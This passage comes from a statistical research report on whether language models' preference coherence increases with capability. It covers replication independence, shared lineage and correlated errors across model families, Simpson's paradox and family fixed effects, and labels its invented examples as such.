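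In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured coherence in medical decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then estimated how heavily each model must weigh each kind of error, and counted how often its decisions were consistent with those weights and its stated probabilities.

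| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt that includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% |

Four rows from three models are too few for a regression, and Yamin and colleagues do not attempt one in their main analysis. The order in their table also changes easily with the prompt. GPT-5 is more consistent with minimal reasoning than with high reasoning under the basic prompt, but the reverse is true under the other prompt. A model can also appear perfectly consistent by always deferring, because a deferral cost of zero fits that behavior, and the models deferred almost every time in some settings.

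Cycles can have causes other than noise or position bias. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, while varying the prompt, the order and the labels. If every option has a fixed utility plus the same kind of random noise, and A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models violated this condition too often for chance to explain.

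The utility model in the 2025 study is more flexible than this, because each outcome has its own variance. For example, if A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and variances of 5, 0.05 and 0.05, then A beats B 59% of the time, B beats C 94% of the time, and A beats C 67% of the time. These choices break the condition even though they follow a single ranking. But Chawla and colleagues also found true cycles, in which each option usually beat the next. No set of utilities can reproduce those, so they propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Describing Gemma 3 12B's choices took about two rankings for the moral dilemmas and one for the jokes, while Gemma 4 31B's took one for the dilemmas and three for the jokes. Which model counts as more coherent therefore depends on the questions.

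*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. Five models each made 12 sets of choices. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 sets, and no model's choices did so in all 12.

### How independent the replications are

A replication tests the trend best if it uses models from other developers. The table counts a model once even if the researchers ran it both with and without reasoning. Overlap is measured against the seven developers in the 2025 study's appendix. All counts are this report's own.

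| Study | Models | Developers | Models from developers in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Zhou and Ackerman | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Chawla and colleagues | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Yamin and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Sharing a developer is a rough sign of relatedness. GPT-5.4 probably has less in common with GPT-4o than two Llama models of the same generation have with each other, so the last column may overstate the overlap.

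One further study, *AI Wellbeing* by Ren and colleagues, supports the trend. It fitted utilities to models' choices about their own experiences, and *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that coherence appeared to increase with scale. But the author list of *AI Wellbeing*, as cited in *Eigenism* (2026), includes Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and several others who worked on the 2025 study.

Wang and colleagues' study is the strongest replication so far because a separate team ran it with new questions and a different way of counting cycles. Still, three quarters of its models come from developers whose models were also in the 2025 study, and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, appear in both. These two are the least capable models in the newer sample and have an outsized influence on its slope. If something in Meta's training made them inconsistent for reasons other than low capability,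 it would strengthen the trend in the newer study and could also strengthen it in the older one.

The five models from developers that the 2025 study did not cover are DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7. Their Intelligence Index scores run from 16 to 50, a range wide enough that a trend could show among them. Wang and colleagues have released the models' responses, so anyone could compute the correlation. With only five points, though, it must be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to reach the usual 5% significance level, and two of the five models come from the same developer, DeepSeek.

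## How closely models from different developers are related

Counting developers is only a rough way to count independent data points, because models from different developers can also be related. They may have been trained on the same web pages, or one may have been trained on the other's answers. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) observe in *PhyloLM* that most newly released models inherit training data or initial weights from earlier ones. Several groups have since found that models' outputs are similar across developers as well as within them. This similarity matters for the regression only if it also makes the models' errors around the fitted line related, which it need not do.

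### Routes of shared lineage

Overlapping web data is the broadest link between models from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains why capable models have similar utilities, but they did not test this. Developers seldom publish their full training data, so outsiders can rarely measure the overlap.

Models are more closely related when a developer builds one from another's weights. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. This fits their understanding that Meta built the vision model on the text model. *A Capitulation Direction* notes that the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters also share a parent. The 2025 study also includes Llama 3.3 70B, which may be a newly fine-tuned version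 of the same base as Llama 3.1 70B, since the two have the same number of parameters.

Fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run, can change a model's preferences while leaving most of what it learned intact. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Two models built on the same base model can therefore have noticeably different preferences.

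The same experiment is an example of training on another model's outputs. The "citizens" were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a person with a profile drawn from US census data. Six of them voted on each question, and the smaller model learned to match the split of the vote, so it could learn how divided the assembly was as well as which option won. Distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's predicted probabilities, can likewise pass on the larger model's decisiveness, and with it a lower cycle probability.

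Outputs can also pass between developers. Human annotation is slow and expensive, so it is attractive to have language models label training data and score answers, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84, which fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Training on such scores would probably make a developer's model more like the judge, but the experiment did not test this.

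### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree even if they are unrelated, because they both give the right answer, so agreement on wrong answers is more informative. Kim and colleagues measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's HELM with 71. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

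They then fitted a regression to all pairs of models to see what predicts this agreement. The last row of the table is this report's own sum of three of their coefficients.

| Effect on agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: unrelated pair of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not included |
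| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, higher accuracy is associated with about six times as much extra agreement between models as having the same developer. On Hugging Face, developer and architecture together matter more than accuracy. Grouping models by developer therefore captures some of their similarity, but how much depends on the sample.

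It can also miss a close relationship. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

However, shared mistakes don't prove shared lineage, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and accurate models may independently give those answers. The pairs of models in the regression also aren't independent. The 71 HELM models form 2,485 pairs, and each model appears in 70 of them, so ordinary standard errors would be too small.

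Goel and colleagues designed a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. On questions with four options, two models with 90% accuracy have a chance agreement of 81.3%. If they agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.46. Two models with 50% accuracy have a chance agreement of 33.3%, so the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.85 (both examples are this report's calculations).

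With this measure, they found that the mistakes of popular frontier models become more similar as the models become more capable. Two groups using different measures have reached this result, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either measure.

### Family trees and open-ended answers

Yax and colleagues borrowed a method from population genetics to reconstruct how models are related. They give each model the beginnings of 128 texts, collect 32 continuations of each, and compare the first four characters. The similarity of two models is

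S = Σ P₁·P₂ / √( Σ P₁² · Σ P₂² )

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each model's continuations that start in a given way, and the sums run over all texts and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S. If one model splits 70–30 between two continuations of a single text and another splits 50–50, S is 0.93 and the distance is 0.07 with a natural logarithm (this report's own calculation).

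An algorithm then turns the distances into a tree. For five Mistral-family models with a known history, the tree had the correct branches. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped known families together. The method doesn't need access to the weights, so it also works for GPT and Claude. Its distances could be used in a phylogenetic regression, which allows closely related models to have more strongly correlated errors.

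The distances also predicted benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues tested these predictions on families they had left out of the fit, because scores can be highly correlated within a family. Relatedness therefore affects the capability scores on the horizontal axis of a coherence plot too.

Models also resemble each other when they aren't given options to choose from. According to Wang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models repeat themselves and each other, and attributed this to training that rewards consensus answers. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues asked 20 models for 20 essays each on any topic, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". But the similarity largely disappeared when the same models received tools and free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot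 set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

Wang and colleagues summarise two more studies from 2026 that also found mixed results. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang and colleagues) reports that models agreed almost perfectly on stated values but often did not act in line with them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster) reports that every tested model avoided financial risk, though to very different degrees.

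### Similar preferences

Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities of every pair of models and found that capable models had more similar utilities, a pattern they call utility convergence. They also fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals. Most models, including ones from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, formed a tight cluster when plotted beside simulated American politicians.

To summarise the trend, they grouped each model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU accuracy and measured how much the utilities varied within each group. This variation had a correlation of −0.976 with MMLU accuracy. The correlation is this strong partly because neighbouring groups contain mostly the same models. With 21 evenly spaced models, averaging each one's value with those of its four nearest neighbours would turn a correlation of −0.90 into about −0.97 (this report's own calculation).

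Utility convergence may also be partly the coherence trend in another form. If a model chooses inconsistently, its fitted utilities contain a lot of noise, and noise weakens any correlation with another model's utilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(q₁·q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of variation in each model's utilities that are not noise. As an invented example, suppose that the true correlation between any two models is 0.8. Two weak models with q = 0.3 would have an observed correlation of 0.24, and two strong ones with q = 0.95 would have 0.76. On a plot this would look like convergence, although the underlying preferences are equally similar in both pairs.

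Wang and colleagues compared preference rankings for every pair of their 20 models, 190 pairs in all. The item and comparison counts in the table follow from the study's design.

| What the models ranked | Items | Comparisons per item | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora question categories | 10 | 180 | 0.79 |
| Individual Quora questions | 200 | 9 | 0.63 |
| GDPval industry sectors | 9 | 160 | 0.53 |
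| Individual GDPval tasks | 180 | 8 | 0.46 |

Only 17 of the 190 pairs are of models from the same developer (this report's count), so these medians mostly describe similarity between models from different developers. The leisure questions account for some of the 0.79. If all models ranked the leisure category first and ordered the other nine at random, the expected correlation would still be 0.27 (this report's calculation). The figures for single questions and tasks are probably too low, because each score depends on only eight or nine answers.

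On the GDPval tasks, models agreed more with others of similar capability. Noise alone cannot explain this, because it would make weak models agree least with each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak and strong models may have been trained differently, or that some preferences appear only in more capable models.

### Similar answers without correlated errors

Coherence measures how consistently a model follows a ranking, whatever that ranking is. If a model reversed all its choices, its coherence would stay the same, because each cycle would still be a cycle and the same utilities with their signs flipped would predict the new choices equally well.

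Three hypothetical models have the same capability score, for which the regression line predicts a cycle probability of 10%. Each has a perfect ranking, but a fraction f of its answers contradict that ranking at random, so its cycle probability is again f·(1 − f).

| Invented model | Ranking | f | Cycle probability | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Original | 5% | 4.8% | −5.2 points |
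| Model 2 | Original | 20% | 16.0% | +6.0 points |
| Model 3 | Reversed | 5% | 4.8% | −5.2 points |

Neither a rank correlation between two models' preferences nor a count of their shared mistakes can show whether their errors are related. Models 1 and 2 have identical preferences but fall on opposite sides of the regression line, while models 1 and 3 disagree on every preference but have the same error.

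It also matters how widely models share an influence. The error of model i, which belongs to family f, can be split into three parts:

e_i = g + u_f + v_i

All models share g, models in the same family share u_f, and v_i is specific to each model. If web data that every developer uses makes all models more coherent by the same amount, that effect is part of g, so it changes the intercept but not the slope or its standard error. The fitted line might then predict poorly for a model trained on very different data, but the errors among the tested models would still be independent. They are not independent if u_f differs between families.

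Several of the routes above could create such differences. A developer might train all its models to answer strictly in the requested format, which would reduce random choices throughout the family. Distillation could pass a large model's decisiveness on to its smaller relatives. A shared position bias would add preference cycles. These effects are all plausible, but their sizes would have to be measured.

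Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring correlated errors in this sense. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating, and correlated these differences across pairs of models. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of this may come from the human, whose misjudgements enter every model's difference. More importantly, each model in this test has hundreds of errors on individual résumés. In a coherence regression each model has only one error, so a correlation can't be calculated for a single pair of models, only by pooling many pairs.

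### Residuals grouped by family

A direct test would take each model's residual, its measured distance from the fitted line, and check whether members of the same family tend to fall on the same side. A simple estimate of the intraclass correlation of the errors is

ρ = (average of ê_i·ê_j over all pairs from the same family) / (average of ê_i² over all models)

where ê_i is the residual of model i. The result is near zero if family members are no more alike than other models, and close to 1 if they have nearly the same residual. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report residuals by family, and no other study discussed in this report does so for preference coherence.

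Position bias, which Wang and colleagues report for each model, allows a partial check. In a linear fit made for this report, the absolute value of the bias on Quora questions falls by 3.6 Elo points for each point on the Intelligence Index. The table gives the residuals for the five developers with more than one model.

| Developer | Distance from the line in Elo points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b −99, o3 +22, GPT 5.2 −93, GPT 5.4 −11 |
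| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku −98, Sonnet 4.5 +117, Sonnet 4.6 +163, Opus 4.6 +74 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash −5, Gemini 3 Flash −79, Gemini 3.1 Pro −9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B −166, Llama 3.3 70B +253 |
| DeepSeek | V3 +151, R1 −18 |

The estimate of ρ is −0.16 for Quora and −0.02 for GDPval, and neither suggests that models from the same developer have similarly strong position biases. The Quora estimate depends heavily on the two Llama models, which are on opposite sides of the line. Leaving that pair out of the numerator raises the estimate to 0.06. Three of the four Claude models are well above the line, but two of those three ran without reasoning, which tends to go with a stronger bias.

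Estimates near zero from only 17 pairs are weak evidence against correlated errors, because a true correlation of 0.3 could easily produce them. Position bias is also only one source of cycles. Cycle probabilities computed from the released responses would be better evidence. The 21 models named in the 2025 study's similarity figure would provide 55 same-developer pairs, but 49 of those consist of two Llama models or two Qwen models, so the estimate would mostly describe those two families.

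## Simpson's paradox and family fixed effects

Differences between developers can make coherence rise with capability across a whole sample even though it falls within every family. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Edward Simpson analysed it for tables of counts in a 1951 paper, *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, and Blyth named it after him in 1972, according to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021). *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) quotes a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Women who take a drug recover less often than women who don't, and the same is true of men, yet overall, people who take the drug recover more often. This can happen if most of those taking it belong to the sex that recovers more often anyway.

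W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) described a related problem. In US census data, foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. But states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53, because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. In a plot of coherence against capability, models correspond to the people and developers to the states.

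### Splitting the pooled slope

The pooled slope is the slope of one line fitted through all models, ignoring family. The within-family slope comes from comparing models only with others of the same family. The between-family slope is the slope of a line fitted through the family averages, each weighted by the number of models in the family.

These three slopes are linked by a simple formula. Write x̄ for the average capability of all models and x̄_f for the average of family f. Each model's distance from the overall average then has two parts:

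x_i − x̄ = (x_i − x̄_f) + (x̄_f − x̄)

Coherence splits in the same way. A least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the capability and coherence distances, divided by the sum of the squared capability distances. Multiplying out the brackets produces some mixed terms, but these cancel because the distances from a family's own average add up to zero. With W for sums within families and B for sums between them, this leaves

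pooled slope = (W_xy + B_xy) / (W_xx + B_xx)

= w · (within-family slope) + (1 − w) · (between-family slope)

where w = W_xx / (W_xx + B_xx) is the share of the variation in capability that lies within families.

The nine models in the next table are invented.

| Family | Capability scores | Coherence scores | Family averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 70, 68, 66 | 50 and 68 |
| B | 55, 65, 75 | 80, 78, 76 | 65 and 78 |
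| C | 70, 80, 90 | 90, 88, 86 | 80 and 88 |

In every family, 10 more points of capability go with 2 fewer points of coherence, so the within-family slope is −0.20. From one family average to the next, capability rises by 15 points and coherence by 10, so the between-family slope is +0.67. The squared capability distances add up to 600 within families and 1,350 between them, so the within-family share, w, is 31%. The pooled slope is 0.31 × (−0.20) + 0.69 × 0.67 = +0.40.

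The pooled correlation is 0.71, and the usual test gives a p-value of 0.03. A researcher who ignored the nine models' families would report that coherence rises significantly with capability, although it falls within each of the three families.

By the same formula, if the within-family slope is negative, the pooled slope is positive only when the between-family slope is positive and more than w/(1 − w) times as steep. This threshold is 0.44 in the example, and it would be 9 if 90% of the variation lay within families. A reversal is therefore unlikely in samples where every family covers most of the capability range.

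### Reversals in published data

Nobody seems to have published a full reversal across families of language models, for coherence or anything else. The closest case groups the data by language rather than by model family. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) correlates statistics of a model's internal representations with outcome measures for questions in African languages. For a statistic called effective rank, one pooled correlation was +0.050 and the correlation within languages was −0.027. The sign changes, but both values are so close to zero that the change hardly matters.

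In the same paper, a statistic called angular dispersion had a pooled correlation of +0.296 with one of the outcomes, which fell to +0.061 after controlling for language. Differences between languages made up 76% of the statistic's variation and so accounted for most of the pooled correlation. The correlation for effective rank instead grew stronger with the same control, from −0.009 to −0.127, even though only 4% of effective rank's variation was between languages. Pooling can therefore hide a weak trend within groups even when little of the variation is between them.

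*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) meets some of the conditions for Simpson's paradox across model families. It reports inverse scaling, meaning larger models did worse, in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral on all five of its benchmarks. The ranking of the four families also stayed the same across benchmarks. If the better families had also contributed the larger models, a line fitted to all the models together could have sloped upwards. But each family covers several sizes, which makes this less likely, and the paper does not report such a line.

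In preference research, a pooled correlation has already hidden opposite trends. Wang and colleagues measured how often models chose the shorter version of a creative task and found almost no correlation with capability across all 20 models (−0.03). But among models that reason before answering, the more capable ones were more inclined to choose the longer version, while the trend was reversed among the other models.

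### Family fixed effects step by step

A family fixed effect is a separate intercept for each family. The regression becomes

y_i = a_f + b·x_i + e_i

with one slope b for everyone and one intercept a_f per family. An equivalent method makes it easier to see what happens. Compute each family's average capability and average coherence, subtract them from the scores of the family's models, and fit a line through the remaining distances.

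In the invented example, this turns each family into the same three points: (−10, +2), (0, 0) and (+10, −2). All nine points lie on a line with a slope of −0.20, which is the within-family slope. The intercepts are 78 for family A, 91 for B and 104 for C, so at equal capability each family is 13 points more coherent than the one before it.

Subtracting family means puts a family with only one model at (0, 0), where it has no influence on the slope. Each intercept also uses up a degree of freedom, roughly one data point's worth of information. With nine models, the pooled line leaves seven degrees of freedom, and giving each of three families its own intercept reduces that to five.

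Family fixed effects remove any influence that changes the coherence of every model in a family by the same amount. If family C's developer adopted a post-training style that raised the coherence of all three of its models by 5 points, the pooled slope would increase from 0.40 to 0.52, while the within-family slope would stay at −0.20. The same applies if a family handles the "Option A or Option B" format unusually well, or often refuses to choose between unpleasant outcomes, as long as the effect is equal for all its models.

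Model families do seem to share habits in how they answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the unusual answers of 105 models, meaning those that differed from the most common answer. For 56 of the 93 models that had a relative in the sample, the model with the most similar unusual answers was a relative. If models chose at random among unusual words of similar popularity, we would expect about 43. However, the study found that how far a model strays from popular answers is a stable trait of the individual model, and family intercepts remove only the part of a trait that relatives share.

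How models are grouped into families also determines which differences the intercepts remove. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Yi-1.5 and Yi-1.5-chat as two families with separate intercepts, although the chat models are fine-tuned versions of the Yi-1.5 models. The chat models are clearly better at following instructions. Putting both in one family would leave this difference in the errors, which could bias the slope if the two versions also had different capability scores.

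### What family intercepts leave in

Family intercepts do not remove differences that grow with size. Suppose the developer of family C puts more effort into training its larger models to answer consistently, which adds 0, 3 and 6 points to its three models' coherence scores and brings them to 90, 91 and 92. The within-family slope across all nine models then changes from −0.20 to −0.10, even though no model's capability has changed. This is a realistic concern because developers have commercial reasons to put more work into their best models.

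Where slopes differ between families, the within-family slope is an average of the separate family slopes, weighted by how much each family's capability scores vary. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), which tests language-model agents in several languages, found large differences between families. Accuracy rose steeply with size in Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, but levelled off early in Qwen2.5. Consistency across languages showed opposite trends. Accuracy varied less between languages in the largest GPT-OSS and Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, but varied more as size increased in Qwen2.5, the ordinary Qwen3 models and xLAM-2. A single slope would average these opposite trends, and grouping by developer would combine the two kinds of Qwen3 model. Random slopes, covered in a later section, let each family have its own slope.

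A family's level can also depend on the prompt. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* found that simple pushback was more likely than emotional pushback to change the answers of most Qwen models, while emotional pushback had more effect on the larger Llama models. A regression that pooled both kinds of pushback and had one intercept per family could account for differences in how easily the families give in, but not in which kind of pushback sways them more.

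Earlier work by the same researchers had found the largest effect in the smallest Llama model, where the odds of giving in were four times as high under emotional pushback. The effect disappeared when they used five paraphrases of each kind of pushback, so the original result had depended on the wording of single sentences. An apparent family trait in a coherence study could likewise come from one prompt template.

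### Which slope answers which question

The within-family slope removes a source of bias, but it isn't necessarily the correct one to use, because it estimates a different quantity from the pooled slope. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* accordingly distinguishes the surprise of seeing a reversal from the problem of deciding what to do about it.

In the invented example, suppose the developer of family A scales up its recipe and reaches a capability score of 70. The within-family slope predicts a coherence of 64, since A's intercept is 78 and coherence falls by 0.2 points for each point of capability. The pooled line predicts 80, which is far too high for this developer. Now suppose an unknown developer releases a model with the same score of 70. The within-family slope can't produce a prediction because nobody knows the new family's intercept. The pooled line's prediction of 80 is then a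 reasonable guess if the new developer resembles the others.

A developer with a large budget can afford both more computing power and more careful post-training. Its models will then be capable and coherent, even if neither property causes the other. Someone forecasting the coherence of the next highly capable model can use such differences between families, but someone asking whether capability produces coherence has to remove them.

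Yair Mundlak showed how to keep both slopes in one regression in his 1978 paper *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*. His method adds the family's average capability as a second predictor:

y_i = a + b·x_i + c·x̄_f + e_i

Here b is the within-family slope and c is the between-family slope minus the within-family slope. In the example, b is −0.20 and c is +0.87. If c is close to zero, the pooled and within-family slopes are nearly equal, so it hardly matters which one is used. But an estimate of c from only a few families is very imprecise.

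Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence "emerges with scale" is mainly about what happens as a model grows, so supporting it requires a positive within-family slope. Predictions about future systems are harder to match to a slope, because the next frontier model will probably come from a known developer but be trained with a new recipe, and neither slope describes that case exactly. A positive within-family slope also wouldn't prove that capability causes coherence, since a developer's recipe changes over time. Size series, which apply one recipe at several model sizes, come closer to testing causation.

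### The 21 ranked models in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues don't publish a table of each model's MMLU accuracy and coherence, so we cannot calculate the within-family slope from their paper. But their similarity figure lists 21 models in order of MMLU accuracy, which is enough to estimate w. The calculations in this part are this report's own and use ranks from 1 (least capable) to 21.

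The squared distances from the average rank add up to 770, of which 692 (90%) is within developers. The average rank is 9.7 for Google, 10.1 for Meta, 10.6 for Alibaba and 15.7 for OpenAI. Three of these four averages are nearly equal, so constant differences between developers can hardly change the slope.

This limits how much of the trend could come from the developers. If coherence depended only on who built a model, its correlation with capability rank could be at most √(1 − w), or 0.32, but the reported correlation is 0.756. A between-developer share of 10% could still hide or create a weak trend, as the effective-rank example shows, but not one this strong.

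The same reasoning gives a minimum for the correlation within developers. If the correlation of 0.756 also holds for the ranks of these 21 models, coherence accounts for 57% of the variation in rank. Developers account for 10%. Together they must account for at least 57%, so coherence must explain at least 47 of the 90 percentage points that developers leave unexplained. The within-developer correlation is therefore at least √(0.47/0.90), or 0.72.

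This conclusion depends on how a family is defined. The table shows this with the three grouping rules used earlier on the appendix list.

| Rule for drawing families | Share of rank variation within families | Highest correlation from constant family differences alone | Lowest within-family correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 90% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Same main generation | 68% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
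| Same version number | 43% | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Under the strictest rule, constant differences between families could produce almost the whole trend. This is probably too pessimistic, because the rule separates close relatives such as the small Llama 3.2 models and the larger Llama 3.1 models. But under the looser rules, a single intercept for Meta cannot remove the effect of improvements in its recipe between Llama 2 and Llama 3.3, which may have raised both capability and coherence.

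The seven Qwen2.5 models avoid this problem because they share a version number and range from rank 1 to rank 18. Under the strictest rule, they account for 62% of the within-family variation. Their coherence scores would therefore be the most useful for checking the trend. Under the developer rule, Meta's models account for 56% and Alibaba's for 30%, so the within-family slope would mostly describe Llama and Qwen.

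The scatter plots may also include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, for a total of 23 models. If both rank above Llama 3.1 405B, the share within developers falls to between 68% and 71%, depending on where GPT-4o ranks relative to them. Constant differences between developers could then produce a correlation of up to 0.56, and the within-developer correlation would have to be at least 0.61. All these limits are approximate because they are based on ranks rather than the actual scores. Still, it is very unlikely that coherence falls with capability within developers in this sample and only appears to rise because of constant differences between developers.

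### The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*

The newer sample offers much less protection. Wang and colleagues publish each model's developer and Intelligence Index score. The squared distances from the average score add up to 4,255, of which 1,955, or 46%, lies within developers (this report's own calculation, like the others below). Constant differences between developers could therefore produce a correlation with cycle probability as strong as −0.74, which is stronger than the reported −0.67. To produce the reported correlation, these differences would have to correlate almost perfectly with the developers' average capability, but the capability scores don't rule this out.

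Fixed effects would test this, but the five developers with only one model each would drop out of the estimate. Estimating five intercepts and one slope from the remaining 15 models leaves nine degrees of freedom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 97% of the within-developer variation, so the slope would be close to an average over these three companies.

One advantage of family fixed effects is that the two Llama models, which strongly affect the pooled line, would have almost no effect on the slope. Their scores are only two points apart, so they account for 0.1% of the within-developer variation.

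The paper doesn't give cycle probabilities for each model, so this section again uses position bias as a rough substitute. The table shows how the size of this bias changes, in Elo points, per additional point on the Intelligence Index.

| Choices | Pooled slope | Within-developer slope | Between-developer slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | −3.6 | −1.7 | −5.3 |
| GDPval tasks | −8.6 | −5.8 | −10.9 |

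In both rows, more capable models tend to have less position bias within developers too, so there is no reversal. But the within-developer slopes are flatter than the pooled ones, by about half for Quora and a third for GDPval, so part of the pooled trend in position bias comes from differences between developers. If cycles follow the same pattern, the pooled line overstates how much they decrease with capability within one developer's models.

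However, the within-developer slopes are very imprecise. Assuming independent errors, the 95% interval runs from −8.3 to 4.9 for Quora and from −16.9 to 5.4 for GDPval. Both intervals include zero and the pooled slope. The slopes also differ between developers. On Quora, the slope is −4.3 for Google, −2.0 for OpenAI and +2.4 for Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least capable of the four Anthropic models in the sample, has the weakest bias of the four.

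Fixed effects would also not remove the influence of reasoning. In the samples from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, only the most capable model reasoned before answering, so comparing models within these developers still mixes capability with reasoning. OpenAI's models are the only sizeable group that largely avoids this problem, because all four had some form of reasoning.

A test on cycle probabilities from the released responses would also have nine degrees of freedom, so the within-developer correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. A trend as strong as the pooled one would reach that level, but a moderately weaker one would not.

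## Studies that vary size or training inside one family

Comparing models within one family rules out differences between developers as an explanation for differences in coherence. Family fixed effects are meant to do the same statistically in regressions across families. In a size series, the parameter count changes while the developer, the data and most of the training recipe stay the same. A finetuning experiment changes only the later training and keeps the size and starting weights the same.

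A single size series shows how coherence changes with size under only one training recipe, and another developer's recipe could give a different slope. The series are also short. With four models, a correlation must be stronger than 0.95 in either direction to reach the usual 5% significance level (this report's calculation). Developers also don't always train the small models in a family the way they train the large one. Ajayi and colleagues point out that distilling small models from larger ones makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

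No study discussed in this report gives the cycle probability or utility model accuracy of every model in a size series. The within-family studies use other measures, so their relevance depends on how close each measure is to preference coherence.

### A survey and the hypothesis it started

Some researchers expect coherence to fall as intelligence rises. The hypothesis comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), which reports a survey. Four people listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. On average, entities that ranked higher on intelligence ranked lower on coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

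The survey records impressions, and its question about coherence combines several ideas. Respondents judged how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, but also whether the entity is a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". These two judgements can differ. A person with many unrelated goals fits a single utility function poorly but may pursue each goal effectively. A thermostat fits one easily because it does only one thing, and Sohl-Dickstein placed it among the most coherent entities in a graph. One reader of his post objected that such simple devices seem to pursue a goal only in the narrow range of situations that suits them.

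### Error-incoherence in three size series

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later tested the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a task into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, and 1 means its failures are pure scatter. To estimate bias and variance, the researchers asked a model each multiple-choice question 30 times, drawing three samples for each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt.

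Error-incoherence differs from preference coherence because it is measured against a correct answer, which preference questions don't have. A model that always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A has cyclic preferences even though its answers show no variance.

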